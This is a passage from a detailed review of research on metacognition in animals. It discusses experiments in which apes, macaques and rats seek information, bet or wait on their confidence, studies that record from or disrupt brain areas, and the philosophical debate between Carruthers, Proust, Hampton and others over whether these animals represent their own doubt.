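| Trial | Chance of a wrong choice | Value of the food | Gain from looking | Worth an easy look? | Worth an awkward look? |
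|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Watched, short wait | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Watched, long wait | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Watched, short wait, better food | 5% | 3 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

An animal that behaved in this way would check even when it was fairly sure, as Call does with his passport. It would stop checking when looking became awkward, unless it had waited a long time or the food was especially good. Call concludes that his apes knew they could be wrong. But the only input this calculation needs from the animal's own mind is an estimate of the chance of a wrong choice. That estimate could be a belief about its memory, or just how strongly it expects food in one tube rather than the other, which is a first-order state.

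Anxiety could also explain the results. Carruthers and others have proposed that an animal in doubt feels anxious or curious and acts on the feeling, without representing what it does or doesn't know. Call accepts that anxiety can explain why apes look more after a delay or for better food. He thinks it cannot explain the effect of effort, because an ape should be just as anxious when the tubes are at an angle, which makes looking harder. But effort can still put off an anxious ape. If an ape is only slightly anxious after watching the hiding, a little extra effort will be enough to stop it from looking, while an ape that has seen nothing will look anyway. The results therefore do not rule out anxiety, provided that it closely follows how likely the animal is to be wrong and how much it stands to lose.

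The macaques in Subias and colleagues' experiments behaved much like Call's apes. Most of them looked less when looking took more effort, but only if they knew where the food was. Capuchins in other studies looked less whether they knew or not. None of the macaques looked less for peanuts than for carrots, although response competition predicts that they should. Since apes and macaques gave similar results, response competition seems a poor explanation of behavior in the tubes task in general, although most individual experiments lack the control needed to rule it out.

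### One trial per monkey

Animals in these experiments usually had dozens of trials, so they could have learned that looking led to a reward. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous metacognition in rhesus monkeys*, gave each of 120 free-ranging monkeys a single trial. An experimenter showed the monkey two empty tubes and set them on the ground in a V with a gap at its point. She then appeared to put a piece of fake fruit into the far end of one tube, either in view or behind a screen, and walked away. A monkey could check both tubes at once from the gap.

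A monkey might go to the gap only because it was in the middle. In two further conditions, the experimenter therefore used a single tube with an opening at each end, so that a monkey at the centre could not see inside. Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too* gives the number of monkeys that went to the centre first:

| Apparatus | Monkey watched the hiding | Screen blocked its view |
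|---|---|---|
| Two tubes, centre useful | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| One tube, centre useless | Fewer than a third | Fewer than a third |

If the screen had no effect, a difference as large as that between 13 and 27 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The monkeys had no practice with the tubes, so they could not have learned during the test when to use the gap. They may have learned something similar elsewhere, since wild monkeys look into many holes for food.

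It is less clear why the 13 monkeys went to the gap after watching. They may have been checking where the fruit was, or they may have gone there because the V pointed towards them and the gap was close. Response competition could still explain the difference between 13 and 27. A monkey that had seen the fruit go into the far end of the right-hand tube would be drawn there, and one that had not would go to the nearest opening. The single tube does not rule this out, because it had no opening at its centre. Subias and colleagues also think the design does too little to control for response competition.

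Scientific American also reports that monkeys took a few seconds longer to start searching when they faced two tubes and had not seen the item being hidden, and suggests that they were considering what to do. The delay could also occur because the monkeys had no strong tendency to go to either tube.

Huang and Rosati (2025) used a similar one-trial test to find out how early the behaviour develops. *Early Emergence of Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports that juveniles, like adults, looked from the central gap more often when they needed to look to locate the food than when they didn't. The monkeys were slower to start when they had to look for information than when they could approach a known reward. Juveniles were also slower than adults to notice that they could look from the gap.

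Juvenile monkeys looked no less selectively than adults, which makes it less likely that selective looking is learned slowly over years of foraging. However, a search routine that monkeys are born with could also appear early. Monkeys do seem to get quicker with age at recognising a good place to look.

### When the evidence conflicts

In all these experiments, the animal either lacks information or has a memory it might want to confirm. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming et al., 2022) instead gave conflicting information to 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds. Each subject looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the one with the bigger reward. Before handing anything over, the experimenter turned the boxes 90 degrees to show a second set of windows. On some trials, lenses in the windows made the other reward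 look bigger. The subject could then look in from the top before making a final choice.

The apes and the five-year-olds looked in more often when the two views conflicted than when they agreed, but the three-year-olds did not. O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes kept track of their reasons for a decision. They also consider a simpler possibility, that the subjects reacted only to the second view. If so, what they had seen earlier should not have affected where they looked first. But subjects were more likely to look first into the box that the second view gave evidence against when the views conflicted than when they agreed, so the earlier view must have mattered. However, they report this result for all the subjects together, and most of them were children.

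A second experiment, with 17 apes, replaced the second view with another animal's choice. The ape saw a reward go into one box, and then its partner chose the other, because the experimenter had secretly shown the partner the reward there. Children of both ages looked again when a partner disagreed with them, but the apes took no notice. In a separate test where the partner knew where the reward was and the ape did not, the apes followed the partner's choice 63% of the time, so they were not ignoring their partners altogether. Children followed the partner's choice about 90% of the time.

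O'Madagain and colleagues see this as a sign that human reasoning is adapted to social life. The apes' indifference may also have been reasonable, given how little they relied on their partners. If an ape is 95% sure where the food is and treats its partner as right 63% of the time, it should still be about 92% sure after a disagreement, so it has little reason to look. A child who treats a partner as right 90% of the time should drop from 95% to 68%. Anyone who has two equally good but contradictory views should be 50% sure of each. How often a subject follows a partner is only a rough guide to how much it trusts that partner, but figures like these could produce the apes' results in both experiments. These figures would not explain why three-year-olds failed to recheck the conflicting views.

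### Lacking information and knowing that one lacks it

The experimenter either hides the food or shows it to the animal, and the animal looks mainly when the food was hidden. Something about the animal must therefore differ between the two cases before it looks, or it would look equally often in both. With the controls for effort, food quality and sound, this is good evidence that apes and macaques are sensitive to missing information.

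The difference could lie entirely in what the animal represents about the tubes. If it saw the food go into the left tube, it represents the food as being there; otherwise, it represents the food as being in one of the two. The second state can lead the animal to look without also thinking that it does not know which tube holds the food. Similarly, a cook who hears the timer but sees that the cake is still pale will check it with a skewer. She has conflicting evidence and looks for the information that would resolve it, but she may be thinking only about the cake.

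O'Madagain and colleagues argue that the best explanation for targeted looking is that animals know what they do not know. They would expect an animal to search at random if hesitation merely triggered the search, but the apes checked the boxes. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* likewise distinguishes an animal that senses a lack of information from one whose search suits the specific thing it is missing. A targeted search does rule out random exploration. But an animal can target its search by asking a question about the world, such as which box holds more food, as easily as by thinking about its own ignorance.

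Subias and colleagues trace this difficulty to the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. They suggest studying the brain as one way to address it, since researchers can disrupt an animal's judgement of its memory and see whether the memory itself survives.

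## Recording and disrupting the brain

An ape that checks a tube and a monkey that bets low both act as if they had estimated their chance of being wrong. Their behaviour doesn't show whether the brain computes that estimate separately or produces it as a by-product of making the decision. Researchers can record from the brain to look for a confidence signal, then disrupt the area that carries it to see what the animal loses. If the same process produced both confidence and the decision, disrupting it should usually impair both.

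### Rats that gave up waiting

In 2008 Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that had learned to sort mixtures of two odours. Earlier work had linked this area, at the front of the brain, to expected rewards. Mixtures close to the boundary between the two categories were the hardest to sort. In one version of the task the reward was delayed, and a rat could give up waiting for it. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that the rats were more likely to give up on uncertain trials.

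The errors are the most informative trials. According to *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain*, the rats were more likely to give up after a wrong answer if the mixture had been easy, and some orbitofrontal neurons also fired more after errors on easy mixtures. This seems backwards at first, but it is what one would expect if confidence is distance from a boundary. Suppose that the boundary is at 0, a hard mixture is at 0.5 and an easy one at 1.5, and that the rat's impression of each varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1:

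| Mixture | Right answers | Average distance from the boundary when right | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Easy | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 |

The rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when its impression is far enough off to cross the boundary, and even then the impression is seldom far past it. As mixtures get easier, confidence therefore rises after right answers and falls after wrong ones.

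A rat that had only learned how often each mixture was rewarded would be equally confident in right and wrong answers to the same mixture, so this pattern rules out that explanation. The pattern is still consistent with the payoff model of Jozefowiez and colleagues, in which the animal learns a value for how the stimulus seems to it on each trial. Kepecs concluded that estimating confidence is a core part of making decisions and probably occurs throughout the animal kingdom. That is plausible, given how simple the calculation is.

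### One signal for choice and confidence

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, looked for confidence in the neurons that form the decision. Two rhesus monkeys watched a patch of dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds. Some dots moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random. The direction was harder to see when the share of dots moving together, called the coherence, was low. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets and got a drink if it was right.

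On a random half of the trials, a third target, the sure bet, appeared during the delay. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a correct choice, so a monkey would earn more on average by taking it whenever its chance of being right was below about 80%. Since the monkey could not predict when the sure bet would appear, it had to decide on a direction on every trial.

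The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials that did not offer it. This held at almost every level of difficulty, and also when the researchers repeated exactly the same pattern of dots, so the monkeys must have used something that varied between viewings of the same stimulus and that an onlooker could not have found in the display.

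Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron responds to a particular region of the screen, and the researchers put one of the direction targets there. The neuron fired faster as evidence built up for that target and more slowly as evidence built up for the other. On trials where the monkey later chose the sure bet, the firing rate stayed between these two levels, even before the sure target had appeared.

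Firing rates varied significantly less between these trials than they would have if the neurons had fired fast on half of them and slowly on the other half, as if the monkey had been sure each time. This suggests that the middling average reflected middling rates on single trials. Chance fluctuations in firing also helped to predict whether the monkey would take the sure bet, again even with identical dots.

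A signal like this can carry both choice and confidence, as the position of the rope in a tug-of-war shows which team is ahead and by how much. Kiani and Shadlen added that elapsed time matters too. If *v* is the balance of evidence at time *t*, the monkey's confidence that the dots are moving right depends on

log [P(right | *v*, *t*) / P(left | *v*, *t*)]

A lead that took a long time to build is a sign of weak motion, so it deserves less confidence. Suppose the motion shifts the balance by either 2 units or 0.2 units a second, with both strengths and both directions equally likely, and random noise adds a standard deviation of 1 unit over a second. A lead of 1 unit for "right" then makes that answer 82% likely to be correct after half a second but only 62% likely after two seconds.

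Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025, *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*) later recorded many of these neurons at once while monkeys answered in their own time. Shortly before a monkey responded, the neurons carried information about whether its choice was correct.

These recordings suggest that a brain can have a confidence signal without a separate monitor, but they don't rule out such a monitor. Another area might use the parietal signal to compute its own estimate of confidence. It is also uncertain how much monkeys rely on the parietal neurons. *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence* cites at least four studies that support a causal role for the parietal area in such decisions and one in which inactivating it had no effect on behaviour.

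### Silencing areas involved in betting

*Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence for a separate process. Two Japanese macaques saw four pictures in a row and then a test picture beside a "not seen" symbol. The right answer was the picture if it had been on the list and the symbol if it had not. A few seconds after answering, the monkeys bet on their answer. A high bet earned the most juice if the answer was right, but led to no juice and a ten-second timeout if it was wrong. A low bet earned a moderate amount either way.

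The researchers first scanned the monkeys with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow brain activity. They compared memory tests that led to high bets with those that led to low ones. When the test picture was one of the first three on the list, part of area 9, in the upper prefrontal cortex, was more active in tests that led to high bets. When the test picture was the last on the list, part of area 6, further back, was more active in tests that led to high bets. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into each of these regions.

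A year later, the same laboratory applied this method to pictures that had not been on the list. Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, found that area 10, at the very front of the brain, was the important one for these. The three results together look like this:

| Area silenced | Bets on the first three pictures | Bets on the last picture | Bets on new pictures | Telling old pictures from new |
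|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of area 9 | Worse | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Part of area 6 | Spared | Worse | Spared | Spared |
| Part of area 10 | Spared | Spared | Worse | Spared |

Neuroscientists call it a dissociation when damage harms one ability and spares another. A single dissociation may just mean that the first ability is more easily disrupted. For example, a monkey that felt slightly unwell might bet carelessly but still recognise pictures. The results for areas 9 and 6 form a double dissociation, because disrupting each area affected a kind of bet that disrupting the other did not. Illness or a loss of interest in juice would not explain this, since either should affect every kind of bet. Injecting salt water had no effect.

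In 2017, the researchers measured the harm with the phi correlation. They checked it by subtracting d′ from meta-d′ and found the same double dissociation. The evidence that memory was spared is less firm, because it rests on finding no reliable change. Each site had nine muscimol sessions, with about 60 trials after each injection, so a small memory loss could have gone unnoticed.

Monkeys with area 10 silenced could still answer "not seen", as Juntendo University (2018) notes, but their bets reflected less accurately whether that answer was right. This result concerns confidence about novelty, which is different from knowing that one has forgotten. In a University of Tokyo announcement, Miyamoto described area 10 as a basis for "the awareness of ignorance", which goes further than the data. A monkey that correctly answers "not seen" isn't ignorant, since it knows that the picture was not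 on the list.

The brain area involved in metacognition may differ between species or tasks. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied macaques with brain lesions. They found that the animals' ability to judge their own memory depended on the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not on the orbitofrontal cortex, where Kepecs had found confidence signals in rats.

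### Wagering time

A choice between a high and a low bet doesn't capture finer degrees of confidence. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Yudian Cai and colleagues therefore had four macaques wager time, a method Lak and colleagues had used with rats. After choosing a picture, the monkey had to keep its hand on it while waiting for water. Water arrived after about 5 to 11 seconds if the choice was right, but never if it was wrong. The monkey could let go at any time and move on, so a longer wait indicated greater confidence.

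To measure how long monkeys would hold on after right answers, the researchers withheld the water on about a fifth of correct trials until the monkey let go. They also classed each trial as high or low confidence by whether the monkey waited long enough to be rewarded if its answer was right. This let them calculate the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

The monkeys did two tasks. In the perceptual task, they chose the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures, depending on the monkey. In the memory task, they watched a four-second film clip and chose which of two frames had come first. Daily accuracy in one task correlated with daily accuracy in the other (0.27), but the ratios showed no reliable correlation (0.11). The ratios were also more similar between different monkeys doing the same task than between different tasks done by the same monkey.

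Cai and colleagues conclude that monkeys' metacognition is highly specific to perception or memory, which seems too strong a claim from four monkeys. A ratio estimated from roughly a hundred trials a day is noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. When the researchers accounted for which task had the higher ratio, only two of the four monkeys showed a reliable difference between tasks. The result is also compatible with Kornell's finding that monkeys could transfer their betting to a new task. A monkey might use the same kind of cue in both tasks but find it more reliable in one.

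Only two of the monkeys, Uranus and Neptune, received brain stimulation. During the perceptual task, the researchers delivered a single magnetic pulse to area 46d, in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the monkey chose. For comparison, they turned the coil away and delivered a sham pulse that made the same sound and vibration.

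Compared with the sham, the early pulse lowered the ratio in both monkeys, but the late pulse did not. Neither pulse changed the monkeys' accuracy, speed or average wait. The early pulse made them wait more after wrong answers and give up on more of the right ones. Without effective stimulation, the monkeys behaved like Kepecs's rats: as the choices got easier, they waited longer after right answers and less after wrong ones. This pattern disappeared with the early pulse.

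This pulse did not affect performance on the primary task, unlike the stimulation in Washburn's experiment, which impaired a monkey's memory. The monkeys can't simply have been distracted by an unpleasant sensation, because the late pulse should have felt the same. The early pulse also seems to have changed which cues they used. In the other conditions, their waits were unrelated to how quickly they had answered. After an early pulse, they tended to wait longer when they had answered quickly, though the correlation was weak (−0.195). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys fell back on their own speed when they lost a better source of information. If so, this is some evidence that they otherwise relied on a different cue.

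The timing fits the parietal recordings, since the pulse had an effect while the monkey was forming its decision. Area 46d may draw on the same accumulating evidence but use it for a different purpose.

### Choosing between skill and luck

In all these experiments, the monkey judges an answer it has given or a decision it is forming. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether macaques can predict how well they will do at a problem before attempting it. In each trial, a monkey first chose between two patches of dots, both moving downwards. The chosen patch then moved to the centre, its motion turned to the left or right, and the monkey had to report the direction. The monkey could not solve the problem in advance because it could not know which way the dots would turn.

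One patch always had 100 white dots, and a right answer always earned juice. The coherence of their motion varied from 3% to 75%, so the chance of juice depended on how accurate the monkey would be. The other patch had between 10 and 90 blue dots that all moved together. Their direction was obvious, but a right answer earned juice only with a probability shown by the number of dots. If a monkey is right 75% of the time at a given coherence, it should choose the white patch over 50 blue dots, but not over 90.

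Over 48 sessions, four macaques on average chose the white patch more often when they were likely to do well on it and less often when the blue patch offered a better chance. Across all levels of difficulty, however, one of the four chose the white patch slightly less often as its expected accuracy on that patch rose. At the four easiest levels of coherence, the effect was in the right direction in all four animals. The researchers chose these levels after seeing the first result, so the second analysis is less convincing than if they had planned it.

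The paper also reports that every animal's choices followed the difference between the two probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the exception used its own expected accuracy, because a monkey can get a positive score just by paying attention to the blue dots. Suppose a monkey's preference for the white patch changes by −0.1 for each unit of its own expected accuracy, which is the wrong direction, and by −1 for each unit of the blue patch's probability. The analysis gives the difference between the two a weight of half of (−0.1 + 1), or 0.45. Even across the whole group, the blue patch's probability had more influence than the monkeys' own expected accuracy, whereas 23 people gave the two about equal weight.

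### Could the monkeys just read the dots?

Coherence is a public cue, and a monkey might have learned how much reward each level usually brings, like the agent that learned to decline hard trials.

Miyamoto and colleagues tested this with white patches of the same coherence, comparing the monkeys' accuracy on those chosen over good blue alternatives with their accuracy on those chosen over poor ones. Suppose, for example, that at a given coherence a monkey is right 90% of the time when alert and 60% when distracted, and that it is alert half the time. If it can tell how well it is doing, it will turn down an 80% blue patch only when alert, and will then be right 90% of the time. It will turn down a 50% blue patch whether alert or not, and be right 75% of the time. A monkey that knows only its average for that coherence would turn down the 80% patch only by mistake, and should be right 75%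 of the time in both cases.

The macaques were more accurate after passing up a good alternative (p = 0.013), and all four showed this pattern. Knowing the usual reward for each coherence level can't explain it. Miyamoto and colleagues say the only explanation is that the monkeys judged their own likely performance on each trial. But the sight of a good blue patch might make a monkey more alert, or giving one up might make it try harder. Monkeys did not improve more in sessions when they were more willing to choose the white patch against the odds. This makes a general willingness to try hard a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out alertness, which can change from one trial to the next.

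Random-dot displays with the same coherence also differ, and some may show their direction more clearly than others. Repeating identical patterns, as Kiani and Shadlen did, would be a good way to check for this. The comparison still makes it likely that the monkeys used something besides coherence, and their own momentary state is a good candidate.

### Two areas, two kinds of probability

The researchers scanned three of the macaques during the first stage. Activity in area 45a, on the lower side of the prefrontal cortex, rose with the monkey's expected accuracy on the white patch. Activity in area 47/12o, nearby, rose with the blue patch's probability of reward. If either area had tracked expected reward in general, it should have responded to both patches. Area 45a showed no such activity later, when the monkey was judging the direction of the dots.

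They then disrupted each area in three macaques with ultrasound focused through the skull. After disruption of area 45a, the monkeys' expected accuracy no longer drew them towards the white patch, and they even avoided it when it was easy and a good choice. After disruption of area 47/12o, the number of blue dots had less influence on their choices. Neither treatment affected how well they judged the direction of the dots in the second stage. The effects of the two treatments were less distinct when both options were blue. Disrupting 47/12o then made choices worse than in the control sessions, but not reliably worse than disrupting 45a did.

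People seem to handle both kinds of probability in one area, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex. Its connections to the regions used in this task resemble those of the two macaque areas combined. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that it evolved when connections like those of area 45a spread into neighbouring cortex.

The design makes it harder to say what the two areas represent, because the monkey's own accuracy always went with white dots of varying coherence and luck always went with blue dots of varying number. The areas might therefore specialise in learning the value of motion and of quantity. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that activity in 45a followed the accuracy that monkeys usually achieved at each coherence, not coherence itself. But an onlooker could also get the monkeys' usual accuracy from records. It would help to swap the features, so that coherence indicated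 the odds of a lottery and the number of dots indicated how hard a problem would be.

### What a separate process implies

Impairing confidence without affecting the decision does not by itself show that the two use different signals. A single signal can produce the same result if its sign gives the answer, its size gives the confidence, and the disturbance changes only its size. Suppose the evidence on three trials is +1, +3 and −2. A disturbance that multiplies these values by 4, 0.5 and 1.5 turns them into +4, +1.5 and −3. Every answer stays the same, but the first trial, which should have the lowest confidence, now has the highest. A single signal is a less likely explanation for the results from area 45a, which showed no sign of taking part in the perceptual decision.

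On balance, the experiments suggest that monkeys' prefrontal cortex does some processing for confidence that the primary task does not need. The monkeys still perceived or remembered the stimulus well enough to answer, so it is harder to explain a bet or a wait as just another reaction to it. The memory load in Smith's sparse/dense task disrupted opting out more than classification, which supports the same view.

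But a process can be separate from the decision without being second-order. The egg-grading machine has a separate circuit for its lamp, so if someone cuts the wire, the machine will lose its warning but sort eggs as accurately as before. Similarly, one area of a monkey's brain might make the decision while another turns evidence into an expectation of juice. Silencing the second area would disrupt the monkey's bets, even if that area represented only how likely juice was.

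A separate process can also be simple. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes an artificial neural network that evolved, in a simulation, to behave much like the monkeys in Hampton's experiment. An important part of its mechanism was a small circuit in which two neurons adjusted the connections leading to a third. An experimenter could find and remove such a circuit, but its existence would not be a reason to think the network believed it had forgotten something.

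Finding that choice and confidence share one parietal signal would not rule out metacognition either, because the monkey might still represent that signal elsewhere as a state of its own. Whether it does depends on what the brain activity represents, and its location is only indirect evidence of that. The 2026 experiment comes closest to the question because it set the monkey's own performance against luck. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest calling the monkeys' judgements metacognitive partly because researchers use that word for the same judgements in people. But a person who chooses the white patch may think "I can do this one", whereas a monkey could make the same choice, for good reasons that vary from trial to trial, because it expects that patch to bring a reward.

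## Rival accounts of what the animals are doing

On the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account, the animals in all these experiments have beliefs, desires and feelings and can weigh one action against another, but none of their thoughts is about their own minds. A monkey picks the white patch, for example, because it expects juice. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), Carruthers agreed with Smith's criticism of the associative models, but objected that Smith's group used "metacognition" for both executive and second-order processes. An executive process controls other processes, as attention controls what an animal perceives, while a second-order process also represents them. Nobody thinks that attention is metacognition, so controlling another process cannot be enough to make a process metacognitive.

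Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, allow that an animal could represent its own doubt crudely, without having a concept of doubt. Similarly, someone who sees a bear only as a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about the bear without knowing that it is one. But the animal would still have to represent the doubt, and they think the experiments give no reason to believe that any animal does.

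### Risk, anxiety and curiosity

In 2008 Carruthers explained opting out in terms of beliefs and desires that vary in strength. Comstock (2019) goes through the explanation step by step in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*. A monkey that sees a clearly dense box strongly believes that pressing "dense" will bring food, so it presses "dense". When the box is near the boundary between dense and sparse, the monkey weakly believes both that it is dense and that it is sparse. The monkey wants food and wants to avoid a timeout, so each response both attracts and repels it. Carruthers proposed a "gatekeeper" mechanism that stops an animal from acting when its options are too close in strength and makes it look for more information instead.

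Couchman, Smith and others replied that the gatekeeper is itself metacognition, because it assesses the output of ordinary cognition and changes the animal's strategy. Comstock defended Carruthers by comparing the gatekeeper to the metal strips in a thermostat, which respond to temperature without being conscious of it. The two sides describe the same mechanism but disagree about whether a process that compares the strengths of beliefs must also represent those beliefs to count as metacognition.

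Carruthers's later work gives feelings a larger role. According to Carruthers and Williams, people and monkeys often decide by imagining each action and reacting to its likely result. When the box is ambiguous, the thought of pressing "dense" brings a timeout to mind and feels bad, so opting out feels better. Carruthers argues that a memory load disrupted opting out in the sparse/dense task because this rehearsal uses working memory.

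The risk account also led to a successful prediction about capuchins. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins rarely opt out because they are less sensitive to risk than macaques. With two possible answers, an animal that guesses is right half the time. In 2016 Beran and others gave capuchins a task with six possible answers, where a guess succeeds only about one time in six, and the capuchins began to opt out of hard trials. However, a capuchin that judged its own uncertainty would also have had more reason to opt out when guesses succeeded less often. The result suggests that capuchins rarely opted out of earlier tasks because guessing succeeded so often, but it doesn't show how a capuchin estimates its chances.

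Memory tests are harder for this account to explain. Carruthers and Williams say that a monkey needs only to have a memory, not to monitor it. If it still has an image of the sample in mind, it expects to succeed and takes the test; otherwise, declining seems better. They add that having a memory just is acting one way with it and another way without it. The pigeons are a problem for this claim, because they remembered pictures well enough to match them but did not decline the tests they were likely to fail. Declining because a memory is missing must therefore take more than memory. Carruthers could reply that pigeons, like capuchins, care little about risk. Researchers could test this by penalizing the pigeons' errors more heavily.

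Carruthers and Williams attribute animals' looking into tubes to curiosity and similar states, which they call questioning attitudes. Curiosity is directed at a question, such as where the food is, just as fear is directed at a danger. Failing to find the answer triggers the state and finding it ends it, but the animal never has to think about its own failure.

Animals seem to want answers for their own sake. Pigeons and monkeys will accept a smaller reward to learn a few seconds early whether food is coming, even though knowing does not make the food more likely. A question can also direct a search. Ten-month-old infants who see a toy apparently pass through a wall tend to bang it on a surface, while those who see it float tend to drop it. If infants of this age lack metacognition, this finding is a good reply to O'Madagain's argument that a targeted search is a sign of knowing what one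 does not know. Carruthers and Williams say nobody has suggested that these infants have metacognition, but other researchers have claimed to find a simple form of it in infants only two months older.

### Feelings of certainty without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees with Carruthers that monkeys can succeed on the tests without any concept of a mental state, but she still calls what they do metacognition (*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, 2019). She distinguishes two kinds. Declarative, or conceptual, metacognition uses concepts such as memory and knowledge, as when someone thinks "I have forgotten my neighbour's name". Procedural metacognition uses feelings of certainty, doubt or difficulty to guide action without those concepts. For example, someone doing a crossword may feel that an answer is wrong and leave the squares blank before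 thinking about why.

Proust builds on the work of the psychologist Asher Koriat, who traces such feelings to how a mental process runs rather than to its content. For example, the brain picks up how long an answer takes to arrive or how many rival answers come to mind. These cues operate unconsciously but produce a conscious feeling, which the person can weigh against other considerations.

An animal could learn from its own successes and failures how well a feeling of ease predicts success, and weigh that feeling against the payoffs. If declining a trial becomes more valuable, the animal should decline more often, but the same trials should still feel easier than others. Proust reports that people behave this way in memory tasks. When the payoffs change, they accept a different number of questions but remain more confident about the same ones.

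She finds further support in children who cannot yet report reliably on their own knowledge. In a 2013 experiment, Paulus, Proust and Sodian taught children aged about three and a half to pair animals with objects. After each test question, the children rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for the pairs they remembered, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

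Goupil and Kouider (2016) hid a toy in one of two boxes and let infants of 12 and 18 months point to one after a delay. The infants then searched inside the box they had chosen, but could not reach the toy. How long they kept searching depended on whether they had chosen correctly, not just on the delay. Proust thinks this rules out memory strength as an explanation, since she expects strength to vary only with the delay. But memories of the same age can differ in strength, as in the fading-trace example. An infant with a strong memory would be more likely to choose the right box and to keep searching it.

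These findings do weaken another of Carruthers's arguments. He and Williams argue that people would be better at metacognition if it were an ancient ability. They say it is rather inaccurate, develops late and varies between cultures, whereas mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel, appears in infancy. They conclude that people judge their own minds by applying mindreading to themselves. But if a procedural form of metacognition exists by the age of one, the argument from late development applies only to the declarative form.

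Some of Proust's evidence fits the risk account equally well. In a 2014 experiment by Zakrzewski and others, monkeys collected tokens by classifying boxes as sparse or dense, and a wrong answer lost them everything they had collected. They could cash in their tokens before answering, though this led to a timeout, and they did so mostly on difficult trials. Proust concludes that they combined their uncertainty with the amount they stood to lose. But an appraisal of risk also combines the chance of a loss with its size.

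Carruthers objects more generally that if detecting and responding to ignorance is enough for metacognition, the word becomes trivial, because many systems in the brain monitor themselves. Proust replies that the brain corrects a reaching arm automatically, whereas someone who feels doubt can act on it or ignore it. She adds that the monitoring someone does before jumping a stream does not serve a cognitive goal, because the person usually asks "can I jump?" and not "do I know enough to jump?" This reply excludes automatic corrections, but it relies on animals having conscious feelings. Proust argues that animals need such feelings to compare certainty with food and effort, and that their brains resemble ours in the relevant areas. These arguments are a reason to take the possibility seriously, though a brain might make the same comparison without feeling.

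### People rely on cues too

Koriat's work also complicates the search for an animal that consults its memory directly. Many people asked for the capital of Australia would immediately think of Sydney and feel sure of it, though the capital is Canberra. How quickly a name comes to mind is a usable sign of knowledge, but here it misleads them. Familiarity can mislead in a similar way, since seeing something repeatedly makes it easier to process and more pleasant. Hampton notes that people combine indirect signs like these with more direct information about their memory.

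Relying on cues therefore doesn't by itself rule out metacognition in an animal, just as it doesn't in the people who trusted large print. But using the same cue as a person isn't enough to show metacognition either. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, point out that an answer can come easily without the person being aware of the ease. One person may notice it and conclude "I know this", while another just feels inclined to bet. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what happens after the cue has had its effect.

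### Private signals and a shared function

Hampton's own account requires less of the animal than Proust's, because a private cue can control behaviour whether or not the animal has any feeling about it. It also raises questions that researchers can study, such as why rhesus monkeys monitor their memories more readily than capuchins do. Hampton thinks monitoring probably evolved because it helps animals control their thinking. It lets a monkey search when it lacks information, stop an effortful search when it has enough, and hold on to a memory it will soon need.

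Carruthers would reply that a state can guide behaviour without the animal representing that state, and that beliefs do this all the time. Hampton can accept this, because his main claim requires only that the cue be private. But he also writes that responses to private signals seem to reflect "thinking about thinking", which does not follow, because a monkey could respond to a weak memory by thinking only about the less preferred food.

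Smith and Beran start from how similarly people and animals perform. In their 2005 review, *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals*, Smith and Washburn count the results among the strongest existing similarities in performance between humans and other animals. Smith et al. (2019) recall that they had wanted to know at what cognitive level people and animals feel doubt, and whether the level is the same, but that criticism of the early experiments shifted the literature's focus. Their question allows for degrees of metacognition, so a macaque's decision to opt out could be more than a habit but less than a judgement the animal could put into words. The memory-load experiment is their best evidence that the decision is more than a habit.

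Researchers who infer similar minds from similar behaviour rely on people's explanations of why they opted out. Carruthers and Williams think these explanations are weak evidence, because people constantly interpret behaviour, including their own, and are often wrong about what caused it. Someone who has just skipped a hard trial will correctly say that she was unsure, but she may not have noticed her uncertainty until someone asked. If so, the ability she uses to explain her choice may not have helped her make it.

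### Giving people the monkeys' bet

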